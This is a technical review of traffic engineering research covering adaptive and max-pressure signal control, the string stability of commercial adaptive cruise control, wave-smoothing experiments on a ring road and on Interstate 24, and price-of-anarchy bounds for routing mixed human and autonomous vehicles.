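n_crit = qT · (T_max − z) / (T_max − T)

T is the desired time between greens, T_max is the longest time allowed between them, q is the average arrival rate and z is the predicted time between the approach's last green and its next one. With T = 120 seconds, T_max = 180 seconds and a side street carrying 180 vehicles an hour, the critical value is 6 vehicles when z is 120 seconds, 3 when z is 150 and zero when z is 180. The signal serves the list in order. Each approach keeps its green until its queue clears or it reaches a maximum green time, which is set so that all approaches fit within T. The priority rule applies only while the list is empty.

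This works whenever the changeover times fit into the part of T that arriving vehicles don't need. Four 5-second changeovers take up 20 of the 120 seconds, so utilization must stay below 100/120 = 0.83. A fixed plan with the same cycle has the same limit. On its own, the second rule gave longer queues than the fixed plan at every level of demand. The combination gave shorter queues than either and also stabilized the two-junction network.

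The combination also had shorter queues than a fixed 90-second cycle on a simulated 9-by-9 network, up to an inflow of 18,700 vehicles an hour. That baseline was weak because the fixed signals had random offsets, so no street had planned green waves. Lämmer and Helbing attribute the combined rule's advantage in a network to keeping queues from blocking the junction behind them. In the main model this is an inference rather than a measured effect, because the model assumes that such blockages never happen.

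### Max-pressure control and finite road space

Max-pressure control needs less prediction and has a guarantee for the whole network. Let xᵢⱼ be the number of vehicles on road i waiting to enter road j, and rⱼₖ the share of traffic on road j that will continue to road k. The weight of the movement from i to j is:

wᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ − Σₖ rⱼₖxⱼₖ

The pressure of a signal phase (a set of movements that get green together) is the sum of cᵢⱼwᵢⱼ over its movements, where cᵢⱼ is the saturation flow. In each time slot, the signal gives green to the phase with the highest pressure. Suppose 20 vehicles are waiting to enter a road that already has a queue of 15, while 8 vehicles on the cross street have a clear road ahead. The weights wᵢⱼ are 20 − 15 = 5 and 8 − 0 = 8. If the saturation flows are equal, the cross street gets green, whereas a rule that served the longest queue would give green to the other approach.

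The guarantee assumes fixed routes and unlimited road space. It works as follows:

1. Measure congestion by the sum of the squared queue lengths. A vehicle that leaves a queue of length x lowers this sum by about 2x, and a vehicle that joins a queue of length y raises it by about 2y.
2. Moving one vehicle from road i towards road j therefore lowers the sum by about 2wᵢⱼ on average. Giving green to a phase lowers it at about twice the phase's pressure.
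3. Each movement belongs to only one junction, so the total reduction is the sum of separate contributions from each junction. If every signal maximizes its own pressure, the signals together lower the sum as fast as possible.
4. If demand is below the network's capacity, some fixed division of green time could serve it with a little to spare and would make the sum fall whenever queues are long. Max-pressure makes it fall at least as fast, so queues cannot grow forever.

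This local rule avoids the earlier failures because step 3 makes each signal's objective include the queue it would create at the next junction. A signal therefore can't reduce its own queues by causing a larger increase elsewhere, at least as measured by squared queue lengths. The rule isn't guaranteed to minimize total delay.

In the two-station example, max-pressure breaks the cycle early. Station 1 stops sending A jobs once the two stations have equal queues of them, about 48 each. Station 2 weights a waiting B job by its service rate of 10 and a departing A job by only 1.67, so it starts serving B jobs when about eight are waiting instead of 150. Station 1 then has B jobs to finish and is no longer idle.

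Real roads have limited space, so a queue can grow long enough to block the junction behind it. This is called *spillback*, and it invalidates step 2 because a green light no longer moves the vehicles waiting to enter the full road. Suppose 40 vehicles are waiting to enter a short road that is full with 10, while 20 vehicles on the cross street have a clear exit. The weights are 30 and 20, so the signal gives green to the blocked movement. Nothing moves, so the signal gives green to the same movement in the next time slot. The queue on the short road can never exceed 10, however severe the congestion beyond it.

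An engineer can program the signal to ignore movements whose exit is full. This avoids the wasted green, but the guarantee still doesn't apply, because it assumes that any green a phase receives will discharge vehicles. Traffic on four full roads around a city block may also lock, with no road able to clear until the next one does. Even if blocking is ignored, a proof that queues stay bounded doesn't show that they will fit on the road. A queue that peaks at 80 vehicles is bounded, but it will still block the junction behind it if the road holds only 30.

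### How much signals matter in heavy congestion

Spillback also limits how much adaptive signals can help. *On the impacts of locally adaptive signal control on urban network stability* (Gayah, Gao and Nagle, 2014) modelled grid networks in which signals divided green time according to the density of traffic on each approach. In moderate congestion, these signals spread traffic more evenly, raised average flow and made gridlock less likely, and the gains grew as the signals became more adaptive. In heavy congestion, the signals had little or no effect because vehicles could not move into the full roads ahead. Directing drivers away from congested areas still helped.

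As a road network fills up, its average flow rises to a peak at a critical density and then falls. Laval and Zhou (2020), in *Congested Urban Networks Tend to be Insensitive to Signal Settings*, simulated many grid layouts and found that, beyond this density, flow tends to be about the same whatever rule the signals follow. In many of these networks, signals that changed at random did about as well as others.

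The strength of this effect depends on block length relative to average green time. A long green can release more vehicles than a short block can hold, which makes spillback likely. Laval and Zhou treat blocks of about 300 metres as long if greens average less than 70 seconds. The threshold is proportional to green time, so a 100-metre block would count as short once greens averaged more than about 23 seconds. In networks with short blocks, signal settings made little difference at any density. In networks with long blocks, better control could help around the critical density, which may explain why earlier simulations of such networks found large benefits.

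These results limit the case against local control as well as the case for it. If a congested network flows equally badly under any rule, a signal that serves only its own queues can't make it much worse. The choice of rule matters most before the network becomes that congested, when it affects how soon queues start to block junctions. A clearing policy is risky at this stage because it uses long greens to empty its own queues, which sends large groups of vehicles into the next block.

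### Local timing and network timing in simulation

A direct test is to optimize the same signals separately and then together. *Traffic Simulation Models to Enhance Signal Timing in an Oversaturated Network* (Srisurin, Guerra and Jarumaneeroj, 2024) did this for six consecutive junctions on Rama VI Street in Bangkok. All the plans were fixed-time and used the same evening-peak traffic flows.

| Timing | Average delay (seconds per car) | Change from existing timings |
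|---|---|---|
| Existing | 140.5 | |
| Each junction optimized separately | 87.8 | −37.5% |
| All six optimized together | 79.3 | −43.5% |

Separate optimization captured 86% of the available gain, mostly because the existing greens were far too long, but it still left delay about 11% higher than joint optimization did. Comparing the two methods isolates the added delay from local timing much better than comparing each with the existing signals, which would make both look excellent.

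Joint timing also lowered the average delay at all six junctions. This is possible because delay at a junction depends on when vehicles arrive, which the neighbouring signals control. Delay fell by about 19% at the fourth and fifth junctions and by between 2% and 9% at the others. At the fifth junction, it fell even though queues were 25% longer.

The 11% figure is a rough estimate. The model's errors against observed traffic reached 6.0% for total queue length and 8.8% for flow. The saturation flows that the paper lists for the second junction also differ between separate timing and the other two plans, so the result for that junction is unreliable. The two junctions with the largest gains don't have this problem.

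Day and Bullock (2016), in *Investigation of Self-Organizing Traffic Signal Control with Graphical Signal Performance Measures*, compared an adaptive local rule with a coordinated plan. The rule, based on a 2005 proposal by Carlos Gershenson, counts vehicles approaching each light. It ends a green when no vehicle is crossing and more than 1.2 times as many vehicles are approaching the red light as the green. It also ends the green if that approach is empty, the exit is blocked or the green reaches its maximum length. Gershenson's original tests used an idealized grid where vehicles leaving one side re-entered on the other. Day and Bullock simulated ten junctions based on central Anderson, Indiana.

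They tested the traffic for which engineers had optimized the coordinated plan and a second pattern with heavier north–south flows. They ran each with no pedestrian phases and with a pedestrian phase in every green. The figures are vehicle-hours of delay per hour:

| Traffic | Pedestrian phases | Coordinated plan | Local rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | None | 53.1 | 32.8 | −38% |
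| As planned | Every green | 40.9 | 56.7 | +39% |
| Changed | None | 113.4 | 50.0 | −56% |
| Changed | Every green | 75.6 | 71.4 | −6% |

The local rule made the whole network worse in one of the four cases, when the coordinated plan suited the traffic and pedestrian phases required long greens. Without pedestrian phases, the rule switched about twice as often as the plan, so a vehicle that missed a green had a short wait. With pedestrian phases, the rule lost that advantage and still lacked the plan's coordination. Traffic on the coordinated east–west streets was slower under the local rule in all four cases.

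The two large gains are partly due to a poor baseline. The coordinated plan had less delay with pedestrian phases than without them, because groups of vehicles on the cross streets happened to arrive during the longer greens. Engineers could use those longer greens even if nobody was crossing. Compared with a plan that did so, the local rule would still reduce delay by about 20% for the traffic the engineers expected and 34% for the changed traffic, instead of 38% and 56%.

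### What a field test at three junctions can show

*Deployment of a Plug-In Multi-Agent System for Traffic Signal Timing* (Torabi, Zalila-Wenkstern and colleagues, 2020) reports a field test of DALI, an adaptive control system, at three junctions on one corridor in Richardson, Texas. DALI ran for about 260 hours, and then the city's usual system ran for another 260. Average delay per vehicle at a junction was 16.73 seconds under DALI, 40.12% less than the 27.94 seconds under the usual system.

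Switching between the two systems within a few weeks largely avoids comparing a new system with badly outdated timings. However, weekends made up 45% of the hours sampled under DALI and only 27% under the usual system, which would lower DALI's average delay if weekend traffic was lighter. In the weekday peak, which gives a fairer comparison, delay still fell by 44%, from 43.2 to 24.38 seconds, so the gain doesn't depend on the mix of days.

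The result also provides little evidence about purely local control, because DALI's signals coordinate with one another. Each signal sends its neighbours data on which vehicles are coming and when. Before changing its timing to relieve congestion, it estimates how much extra traffic the change would send to nearby junctions. Those junctions calculate the effect on their own neighbours, and the request travels outwards until the effect is negligible or it reaches the edge of the city. The first signal then uses the replies to determine whether to make the change. DALI thus accounts for an externality that a purely local controller would ignore. Its success is consistent with the Bangkok result that cooperation helps, but the field test did not compare it with a version without cooperation.

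Torabi and colleagues measured delay only at the three junctions. Each carried an average of 725 vehicles an hour, and delay fell by 11.21 seconds per vehicle, a total saving of about 6.8 vehicle-hours every hour. An increase of 3.4 seconds per vehicle at ten surrounding junctions with the same traffic would cancel that saving. Nothing suggests that such an increase occurred, but the measurements could not have detected it.

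Most corridor evaluations share this gap, and it matters even if no driver changes route. Retiming a corridor may leave vehicles queuing at its entrances, on side roads beyond the last detector. It may also release larger groups of vehicles into the next junction outside the study area.

### When only some junctions are adaptive

Most adaptive signals operate among conventional ones. Torabi and colleagues put adoption in the United States at only 4% of signalized junctions, roughly 12,000 of more than 300,000. They cite the cost of detectors, a shortage of skilled staff and doubts about the benefits as reasons for the low adoption.

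The share of signals under adaptive control can also change from hour to hour. In Richardson, a DALI signal returned control to the city's system if it lost contact with its controller for more than two minutes or when heavy rain slowed communications. A network designed for full adoption may therefore have only partial adoption during its most difficult hours.

In the two-station example, the queue grows without limit only when *both* stations serve departing jobs first, so harm need not rise steadily with adoption. If station 1 serves departing jobs first but station 2 serves entering jobs first, B jobs have priority at both stations. They take up 60% of station 1's time and 10% of station 2's, leaving enough for the A jobs, which need 10% and 60%. The initial queue of 100 A jobs clears after 200 units of time. If the network instead starts with 100 B jobs at station 2, 150 A jobs build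 up at station 1, but the network is empty after 450 units.

A pilot at one station would therefore show no instability, which would appear only when the second station adopted the same rule. Real signals don't follow such strict priorities, so the example can't be used to estimate what adoption share is dangerous in a city. It does show that a successful trial at a few junctions isn't enough to predict what will happen when neighbouring junctions adopt the same rule.

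Partial adoption can also cause a problem that full adoption would avoid. A coordinated plan depends on groups of vehicles arriving at the same point in every cycle. In Day and Bullock's simulation without pedestrian phases, the coordinated signals had a 62-second cycle, while the local rule produced irregular cycles averaging 32 to 40 seconds. If only one junction on a coordinated street used the local rule, it would release vehicles at times that did not match its neighbours' fixed green periods. Those neighbours could not adjust to the new arrivals as other adaptive signals could.

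The size of this effect is an open question. Lämmer and Helbing say their signals can work alongside fixed ones at other junctions, but in their network simulation they changed all the signals at once, as did Day and Bullock in theirs. A more informative experiment would convert the junctions one at a time, in different orders, and measure delay across the network after each change.

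## Automated car-following and stop-and-go waves

Vehicles on a motorway affect one another much as neighbouring junctions do. Each car adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead, which makes the car behind adjust in turn. If every car slows a little more than the one in front, light braking can bring traffic to a standstill further back. Human drivers produce these stop-and-go waves even without a crash or a bottleneck. Automated speed control can weaken or strengthen the waves.

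### How a small slowdown grows

Adaptive cruise control usually tries to keep a fixed *time gap* to the vehicle ahead, so the distance it leaves grows with speed. Suppose the time gap is one second and the vehicle ahead suddenly slows by 3 metres per second. At the lower speed, the following car needs 3 metres less space. But if its controller takes one second to react and then brakes evenly for two more to match the new speed, the distance shrinks by 6 metres. The car is now 3 metres too close and must drive more slowly than the vehicle ahead for a while to regain that distance. The next car back therefore faces a slowdown of more than 3 metres per second. With a two-second gap, the first car would need 6 metres less space at the lower speed, so it would not have to slow below the speed of the vehicle ahead.

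Engineers treat a speed disturbance as a mixture of oscillations at different frequencies. The *gain* at a given frequency is the size of the oscillation in one car's speed divided by the size of the oscillation in the speed of the vehicle ahead. *String stability* means the gain is at most 1 at every frequency, so no oscillation grows as it passes back along the line of cars.

A gain only slightly above 1 matters because it compounds. With a gain of 1.1 per car, a 5 km/h dip in speed becomes 13 km/h after ten cars and 34 km/h after twenty. After thirty cars it would reach 87 km/h, enough to stop traffic moving at 80 km/h. With a gain of 0.9, the same dip shrinks to less than 2 km/h after ten cars.

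Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, describe cruise control with a simple model:

acceleration = k₁ × (actual distance − desired distance) + k₂ × (speed of the vehicle ahead − own speed)

The desired distance is a fixed spacing plus the time gap T multiplied by the car's speed. Without sensor delay, the square of the gain at angular frequency ω is:

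(k₁² + k₂²ω²) / [(k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁T + k₂)²ω²]

This is at most 1 at every frequency exactly when k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2. Sensor delay makes string stability harder to achieve.

Meeting the condition for string stability can make the ride less comfortable. With a one-second gap and k₁ = 0.05, k₂ must be at least 0.975. A speed difference of 3 metres per second then calls for braking at about 2.9 metres per second squared, which passengers would notice. Setting k₂ to 0.25 reduces the braking to 0.75 metres per second squared, but the line of cars is no longer string stable, so drivers further back have to brake more. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that commercial systems focus mainly on safety and comfort rather than traffic efficiency.

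### Road tests of commercial cruise control

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 cars from two manufacturers, ranging from a compact hatchback to a full-size SUV. In each test, a lead car drove a set pattern of speeds and the test car followed it under adaptive cruise control. They recorded over 1,200 miles of driving and fitted the model, with a sensor delay, to each car at its shortest and longest gap settings. All seven cars were string unstable at both settings. With the fitted values, k₁T² + 2k₂T lies between 0.30 and 0.89, far below the minimum of 2 required for stability.

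They then checked the result with a line of eight cars. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and seven identical cars followed at their shortest gap setting. Each car slowed more than the one ahead, until the last fell below 25 mph and its cruise control switched off. The 6 mph dip had grown to at least 25 mph, which implies an average gain of about 1.23 per car. The fitted model had predicted a smaller drop.

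A string-unstable system can amplify some disturbances and dampen others. In the model fitted to the car in this test, the gain peaks at about 1.28 for oscillations with a period of roughly 35 seconds, while those with a period of 10 seconds shrink by nearly half at each car. A sudden dip in speed contains both slow and fast oscillations, so it grows more slowly than the peak gain suggests. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found that the cruise control of a 2015 electric car was string unstable but that moderately long lines of such cars could still dampen some disturbances.

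These tests compare cruise control with a standard that human drivers also fail to meet. The 2018-model study notes that commercial systems may still amplify disturbances less than people do, in which case adopting them would make traffic smoother, but it leaves that comparison to later work. The results therefore show that these cars can create waves, but not that they made traffic worse. The tests also covered only 2015 and 2018 models, and newer driver-assistance systems or robotaxis may follow other vehicles quite differently.

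### The gap setting and the capacity of a lane

The gap setting also determines how many cars a lane can carry. The car in the eight-car test had a fitted time gap of 0.82 seconds at its shortest setting and 2.05 seconds at its longest. At 55 mph, if each car is 5 metres long, the fitted spacing allows one car to pass every 1.35 seconds at the shortest setting and every 2.5 seconds at the longest. The comparison assumes that human drivers pass every 1.8 seconds on average, or 2,000 an hour. The table gives the resulting capacity in vehicles per hour if traffic flows steadily and each car keeps the same spacing whatever vehicle is ahead.

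| Share of cars using cruise control | Shortest gap setting | Longest gap setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 2,110 | 1,860 |
| 50% | 2,290 | 1,670 |
| 100% | 2,670 | 1,440 |

The same car at the same adoption share can therefore raise or lower capacity, depending on which setting its driver selects. A cautious driver who chooses the longest gap takes up road space that others could have used. (Where shorter gaps do add capacity, they can also change which roads drivers choose.)

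The table doesn't show how much each setting amplifies waves. In the fitted model, the peak gain is about 1.28 at the shortest setting and 1.16 at the longest, so the setting that lets the most cars through also amplifies waves fastest. Once a wave forms, a lane may carry far less than its theoretical capacity. Making the controller respond more strongly to speed differences would reduce this tradeoff but make the ride less comfortable.

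### One controlled car on a ring road

A controller designed for the traffic behind it can have the opposite effect. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 metres around. The setup followed an earlier Japanese experiment in which waves had formed without any obstacle or lane change. One car could drive autonomously, though a person steered it throughout. The other drivers were told to drive safely but to focus on closing any gap that opened ahead.

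In the first run, the controlled car tried to hold a fixed target speed close to the average speed of the traffic. When the car ahead sped up, the controlled car let a gap open, and when the car ahead slowed, it used that gap instead of braking. If the gap became too small, the controller reduced its speed for safety. The researchers changed the target speed several times during the run:

| Phase of the run | Variation in speed (standard deviation, m/s) | Fuel use (litres per 100 km) | Throughput (vehicles per hour) |
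|---|---|---|---|
| Wave under human driving | 3.31 | 24.6 | 1,827 |
| Target speed 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 18.0 | 1,780 |
| Target speed 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 15.0 | 1,915 |
| Target speed 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 14.1 | 2,085 |
| Target speed 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 17.7 | 1,952 |
| Target speed 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 | 16.7 | 1,938 |
| Human driving again | 1.44 | 17.4 | 2,133 |

When the controlled car's target speed was 7.5 metres per second, speed variation was 81% lower than during the original wave and fuel use was 43% lower. At 8 metres per second, the car was faster than the surrounding traffic, so it kept catching up and having to slow down, and the wave returned. Raising one car's target speed by half a metre per second undid much of the benefit, while the share of controlled cars stayed at one in 21.

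Automation wasn't essential, since a trained driver holding a steady speed by hand reduced the variation by about half in a second run. A third run used a controller that calculated its target speed from the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds, roughly one lap. This cut the variation by 55% and fuel use by 28%.

The experiment is much better evidence of smoother driving and lower fuel use than of extra capacity. Throughput rose by 14% in the first run and 10% in the second but fell by 2.5% in the third. These figures compare the first wave with the *best* period under control, which favours the controller. In the first run, throughput was highest after the controller had been switched off.

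A ring also makes the task easier. The controlled car keeps meeting the same wave and can weaken it on every lap, whereas new waves keep arriving on an open road. On a single lane, nobody can move into the gap that the car needs to absorb a wave, but on a motorway other drivers would often fill it. If traffic speed swings 5 metres per second above and below its average once a minute, a car that holds the average speed needs a gap that varies by about 95 metres.

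### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, a consortium of universities and carmakers tried the idea in rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Lee and colleagues describe a two-level system for 100 cars. A central planner used live traffic data to send each car a target speed, and a controller on board combined this with the car's own measurements. On 97 of the cars, the controller changed the speed and gap settings of the factory-fitted cruise control. The researchers had trained it in simulation with a reward that penalized hard acceleration, departures from the planned speed, unsafe or excessive gaps, and the average fuel use of a group of vehicles. The reward therefore included some of the effects on other vehicles that ordinary cruise control ignores.

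The team split the cars between two routes to keep the experiment from causing congestion itself. They had first considered a single loop for all the cars but expected it to overload an exit ramp and send a queue back onto the motorway.

The researchers used 276 roadside cameras to track every vehicle on about four miles of the road, and calculated fuel use from speeds, accelerations and road gradients. The controllers were active 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% the next day, because the drivers had become more comfortable with them and communications were more reliable.

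The waves did not disappear, and Lee and colleagues had not expected them to with so few controlled cars. They say only that the cars may have improved overall traffic efficiency, citing particular episodes. In one wave on the first day, the oscillation weakened as two active cars passed through it, grew again as four inactive cars did, and weakened once more behind several active ones. An area of very high fuel use that morning also coincided with a group of inactive controllers. The next day had neither such a group nor a similarly large area of high fuel use.

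That pattern would arise if the controllers calmed traffic, but it could also arise if severe waves turned the controllers off. Cruise control may switch off when another vehicle cuts in closely or the car ahead brakes hard, and both are likely in bad congestion. Traffic may also have differed between the two days, and there was no matched comparison with the controllers switched off.

The clearest measurement comes from *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023), which studied a single controlled car, a Toyota RAV4, as it passed through one wave on 16 November. In the car's lane, the variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² among vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead of it and 9.4 m²/s² among those in the first 400 metres behind it, a fall of 52%. In a lane without a controlled car, the wave continued through the whole section.

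The effect faded with distance:

| Stretch of traffic behind the controlled car | Speed variance compared with traffic ahead |
|---|---|
| First 200 m | −58% |
| First 600 m | −52% |
| First 800 m | −41% |
| First 1,000 m | −22% |
| First 1,200 m | −11% |
| First 1,400 m | +5% |

Comparing traffic just ahead of and just behind the car avoids most day-to-day differences. But this was one car in one wave, and a wave may change for other reasons as it travels. The study also measured variation in speed, which doesn't show how much time or fuel drivers saved.

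Later estimates are more optimistic. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a blog post from researchers at Berkeley, gives energy savings of 15–20% for traffic near the controlled cars, not for the whole motorway. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) reconstructs more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories from nine weeks of weekday rush hours recorded by the same cameras. This much larger sample can show how much pollution the waves cause, but it doesn't establish how much of that pollution a real controller could remove.

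### Why the same adoption share can help or harm

The effect of adoption depends on how much a typical human driver amplifies a disturbance and how much an automated car amplifies or dampens it. Suppose each human driver has a gain of 1.05 for some oscillation. Over a line of 30 human drivers, the oscillation grows to 4.3 times its original size. If six of them (20%) are replaced by automated cars with a gain of 1.23, as in the eight-car test, it grows to 11 times its original size. If the automated cars have a gain of 0.8 instead, it shrinks to 0.85 times.

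This simple model also gives the share of controlled cars needed to stop the wave from growing. If g is the gain of a human driver and a is the gain of a controlled car, the share must be at least ln g / (ln g − ln a). With g = 1.05, that is 18% for a = 0.8 but only 5% for a = 0.4. At the same g, adding more cars with a gain above 1.05 always makes the wave worse. But if human drivers had a gain above 1.23, the cruise control in the eight-car test would reduce the wave's growth. The missing comparison with human drivers is therefore needed to tell whether today's adoption helps or harms.

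At very low shares, each controlled car has to offset the wave growth caused by many human drivers. Hayat and colleagues expected controlled cars to make up 1–3% of traffic on Interstate 24, with 30 to 100 human-driven vehicles around each. At a share of 1%, 99 human drivers, each with a gain of 1.05, would multiply a small oscillation about 125-fold before it reached the next controlled car. Even a car that removed a wave completely would have enough human drivers behind it for a new one to form. Behind the Toyota, strong oscillations began to return after about 600 metres, which fits this account. If vehicles are 25 metres apart, that distance holds 24 of them, so the calmer stretches would join up only if roughly 4% of the cars in each lane were controlled.

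These calculations model one oscillation in one lane and ignore lane changes, so the percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts. The calculations still explain why a small share of cars with well-designed controllers could calm traffic, while the same share with ordinary cruise control doesn't help or makes traffic worse.

It is unclear whether carmakers would sell such controllers. Stern and colleagues point out that a car driving at the average speed of traffic covers the same distance in the same time. It also brakes less. But its occupants may dislike leaving a long gap that others can enter, and much of the benefit goes to the drivers behind. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) observe in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* that methods for improving traffic with autonomous vehicles often make those vehicles worse off.

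## Self-interested autonomous vehicles and roads that gain capacity

Autonomous vehicles that follow other vehicles closely can raise a road's capacity. But if every vehicle, automated or not, looks for its own quickest route, the extra capacity can make the average trip take longer.

### Two models of road capacity

Suppose a human-driven vehicle passes a point two seconds after the vehicle ahead, and an autonomous vehicle passes it one second after. A lane then carries 3,600/2 = 1,800 human-driven vehicles an hour or 3,600 autonomous ones. Lazar and colleagues give two formulas for mixed traffic, because capacity depends on which vehicles an autonomous vehicle can follow closely.

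If it can follow *any* vehicle closely, a share α of the traffic has the short gap t_A and the rest has the human gap t_H:

capacity = 3,600 / [αt_A + (1 − α)t_H]

If it can follow only *another autonomous vehicle* closely, perhaps because the two must exchange messages, a short gap needs an autonomous vehicle at both ends. In randomly mixed traffic this is true of a share α² of the gaps:

capacity = 3,600 / [α²t_A + (1 − α²)t_H]

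| Autonomous share | Short gap behind any vehicle (vehicles an hour) | Short gap only behind another autonomous vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 10% | 1,895 | 1,809 |
| 25% | 2,057 | 1,858 |
| 50% | 2,400 | 2,057 |
| 75% | 2,880 | 2,504 |
| 100% | 3,600 | 3,600 |

When half the vehicles are autonomous, the average gap is 1.5 seconds in one model and 1.75 seconds in the other. In both models, most of the capacity gain comes when the autonomous share is high. At a 10% share, there is almost no gain in the model where an autonomous vehicle needs an autonomous partner to shorten its gap.

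The order of the vehicles matters when that need exists. At a 50% share, autonomous vehicles add no capacity if they alternate with human-driven ones, whereas putting them all in one long platoon gives a capacity of about 2,400. Vehicles that rearrange themselves into platoons would reach a capacity between the values given by the two formulas.

Pedarsani (2018), in *Control and Management of Urban Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, uses more optimistic figures of 1,900 vehicles an hour for human drivers and 4,500 for vehicles that communicate with one another. At a 50% share, the formulas give about 2,670 and 2,220. Pedarsani checked both formulas in a traffic simulator, which doesn't test whether real cars would keep such short gaps. At its longest setting, the cruise control in the eight-car road test left more space than a typical human driver. Lazar and colleagues also allow for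 longer gaps than human drivers leave, and suggest that autonomous vehicles may need them on neighbourhood streets to keep pedestrians safe.

### Why the usual bound on the price of anarchy fails

When delay rises linearly with flow, the 4/3 bound on the price of anarchy depends on every extra vehicle on a road adding the same delay. Suppose a human-driven vehicle takes up k times as much road as an autonomous one. With x human-driven and y autonomous vehicles, the travel time is b + a(kx + y), where b is the travel time on an empty road. An extra human-driven vehicle delays everyone on the road by ka, while an extra autonomous vehicle delays them by only a, but both types have the same travel time. Drivers choosing the quickest route therefore have no reason to sort themselves by type, although sorting could save a great deal of time.

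Lazar and colleagues use an extreme example to show that the ratio has no limit. In round numbers, 100 human drivers and 900 autonomous vehicles choose between two roads. One road always takes 10 minutes. The other takes one minute for every 10 human drivers on it, and autonomous vehicles add no delay.

- If everyone uses the second road, the trip takes 10 minutes. Nobody can save time by switching, so this is an equilibrium, with a total of 10,000 vehicle-minutes.
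- If a planner sends the human drivers to the first road, they still take 10 minutes, but the autonomous vehicles take none. The total is 1,000.

The price of anarchy is 10, and a larger proportion of autonomous vehicles would raise it further. But automation has not slowed anyone down. If all 1,000 vehicles had human drivers, 900 would use the first road, 100 would use the second, and every trip would take the same 10 minutes. The price of anarchy would then be 1.03, because a planner could reduce total travel time only from 10,000 to 9,750 vehicle-minutes. Automation raised the price of anarchy by lowering the best achievable travel time while leaving the equilibrium travel time unchanged. An unbounded price of anarchy therefore means that selfish routing can waste almost all of the potential benefit of automation.

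### A bound that depends on the difference between vehicles

A finite bound returns once the difference between the two types has a limit. Lazar and colleagues define the *degree of asymmetry*, k, as the largest ratio between the road space that the two types need on any road in the network. Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2017), in *The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, proved a bound for straight-line delay and k below 4. The argument compares the equilibrium total C with the optimum:

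1. Freeze every road's travel time at its equilibrium value. Nobody can find a quicker route at these times, so moving everyone to the routes of the optimum would give a total of at least C.
2. The real total at the optimum can be lower, because some roads become quicker when traffic moves. On any one road, this saving is greatest if human drivers filled it at equilibrium and autonomous vehicles replace them at the optimum. Even then, it is at most k/4 of the road's equilibrium total.
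3. The optimum is therefore at least C − kC/4, so the price of anarchy is at most 4/(4 − k).

With k = 1 this is the familiar 4/3. For larger differences, the 2018 paper adds a second bound of 4k/3, which is the lower of the two when k is above 3. It also covers steeper delay curves, including the fourth-power curve common in traffic planning:

| Degree of asymmetry k | Bound with straight-line delay | Bound with fourth-power delay |
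|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.15 |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 34 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 174 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 551 |

Lazar and colleagues consider values of k from 1 to 4 realistic. The one-second and two-second gaps above give k = 2.

One network reaches the bound of 2. Human drivers take up twice as much road as autonomous vehicles on a motorway, and the reverse is true on a neighbourhood street. If one unit of human traffic uses the motorway and one unit of autonomous traffic uses the street, every trip takes 2 units of time, compared with 1 if they swap roads. Both patterns are equilibria, meaning no driver can get a shorter trip by switching roads alone, so selfish drivers could settle into either. If delay instead grows with the fourth power of traffic, trips in the slow pattern take 16 times as long as in the fast one.

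The example depends on autonomous vehicles needing more space on one of the roads. When they need less space on every road, the worst example Lazar and colleagues give for k = 2 has a ratio of 1.52. The very large bounds for steep delay curves are therefore better treated as weak guarantees than as forecasts.

Kolarich and Mehr (2022), in *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks*, note that the bound is independent of the adoption share. It therefore also can't be used to tell when in the transition the risk is greatest. A related guarantee is that, when delay rises linearly with traffic, selfish routing at equilibrium produces no more total delay than optimal routing would with 1 + k/4 times as many vehicles of each type, or 50% more when k = 2.

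These are theorems about a simplified road network. They assume that:

- The two types mix at random, and autonomous vehicles affect traffic only through their shorter or longer gaps.
- Demand is fixed, and each vehicle is a negligible part of the traffic.
- Delay on a road rises with its flow and depends on no other road.

Real traffic violates the last assumption in two ways. A jammed road can have a long delay despite a low flow, and adaptive signals link the delays on competing roads. The 2017 paper gives a bound for some linked networks, but only under additional conditions.

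### How extra capacity can raise total delay

Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, compared the equilibrium with and without autonomous vehicles, using the model in which autonomous vehicles can follow any vehicle closely. They kept demand fixed, replaced some human drivers with autonomous vehicles and let everyone choose the quickest route.

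One of their networks has three towns, A, B and C. Seventeen units of traffic travel from A to B, 90 from B to C and 20 from A to C. Travel time on the A–B and B–C roads equals each road's flow. The direct A–C road takes 90 plus its flow, and drivers going from A to C can also travel through B. Only A–B travellers adopt autonomous vehicles, which take up a quarter of the road space of human-driven ones.

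Solving for the equilibrium at each adoption share gives:

| Autonomous share of A–B travellers | A–C traffic going through B | A–B trip time | B–C trip time | A–C trip time | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 18.0 | 91.0 | 109.0 | 10,676 |
| 25% | 2.1 | 15.9 | 92.1 | 107.9 | 10,714 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 13.8 | 93.1 | 106.9 | 10,753 |
| 75% | 4.2 | 11.6 | 94.2 | 105.8 | 10,791 |
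| 100% | 5.3 | 9.5 | 95.3 | 104.8 | 10,829 |

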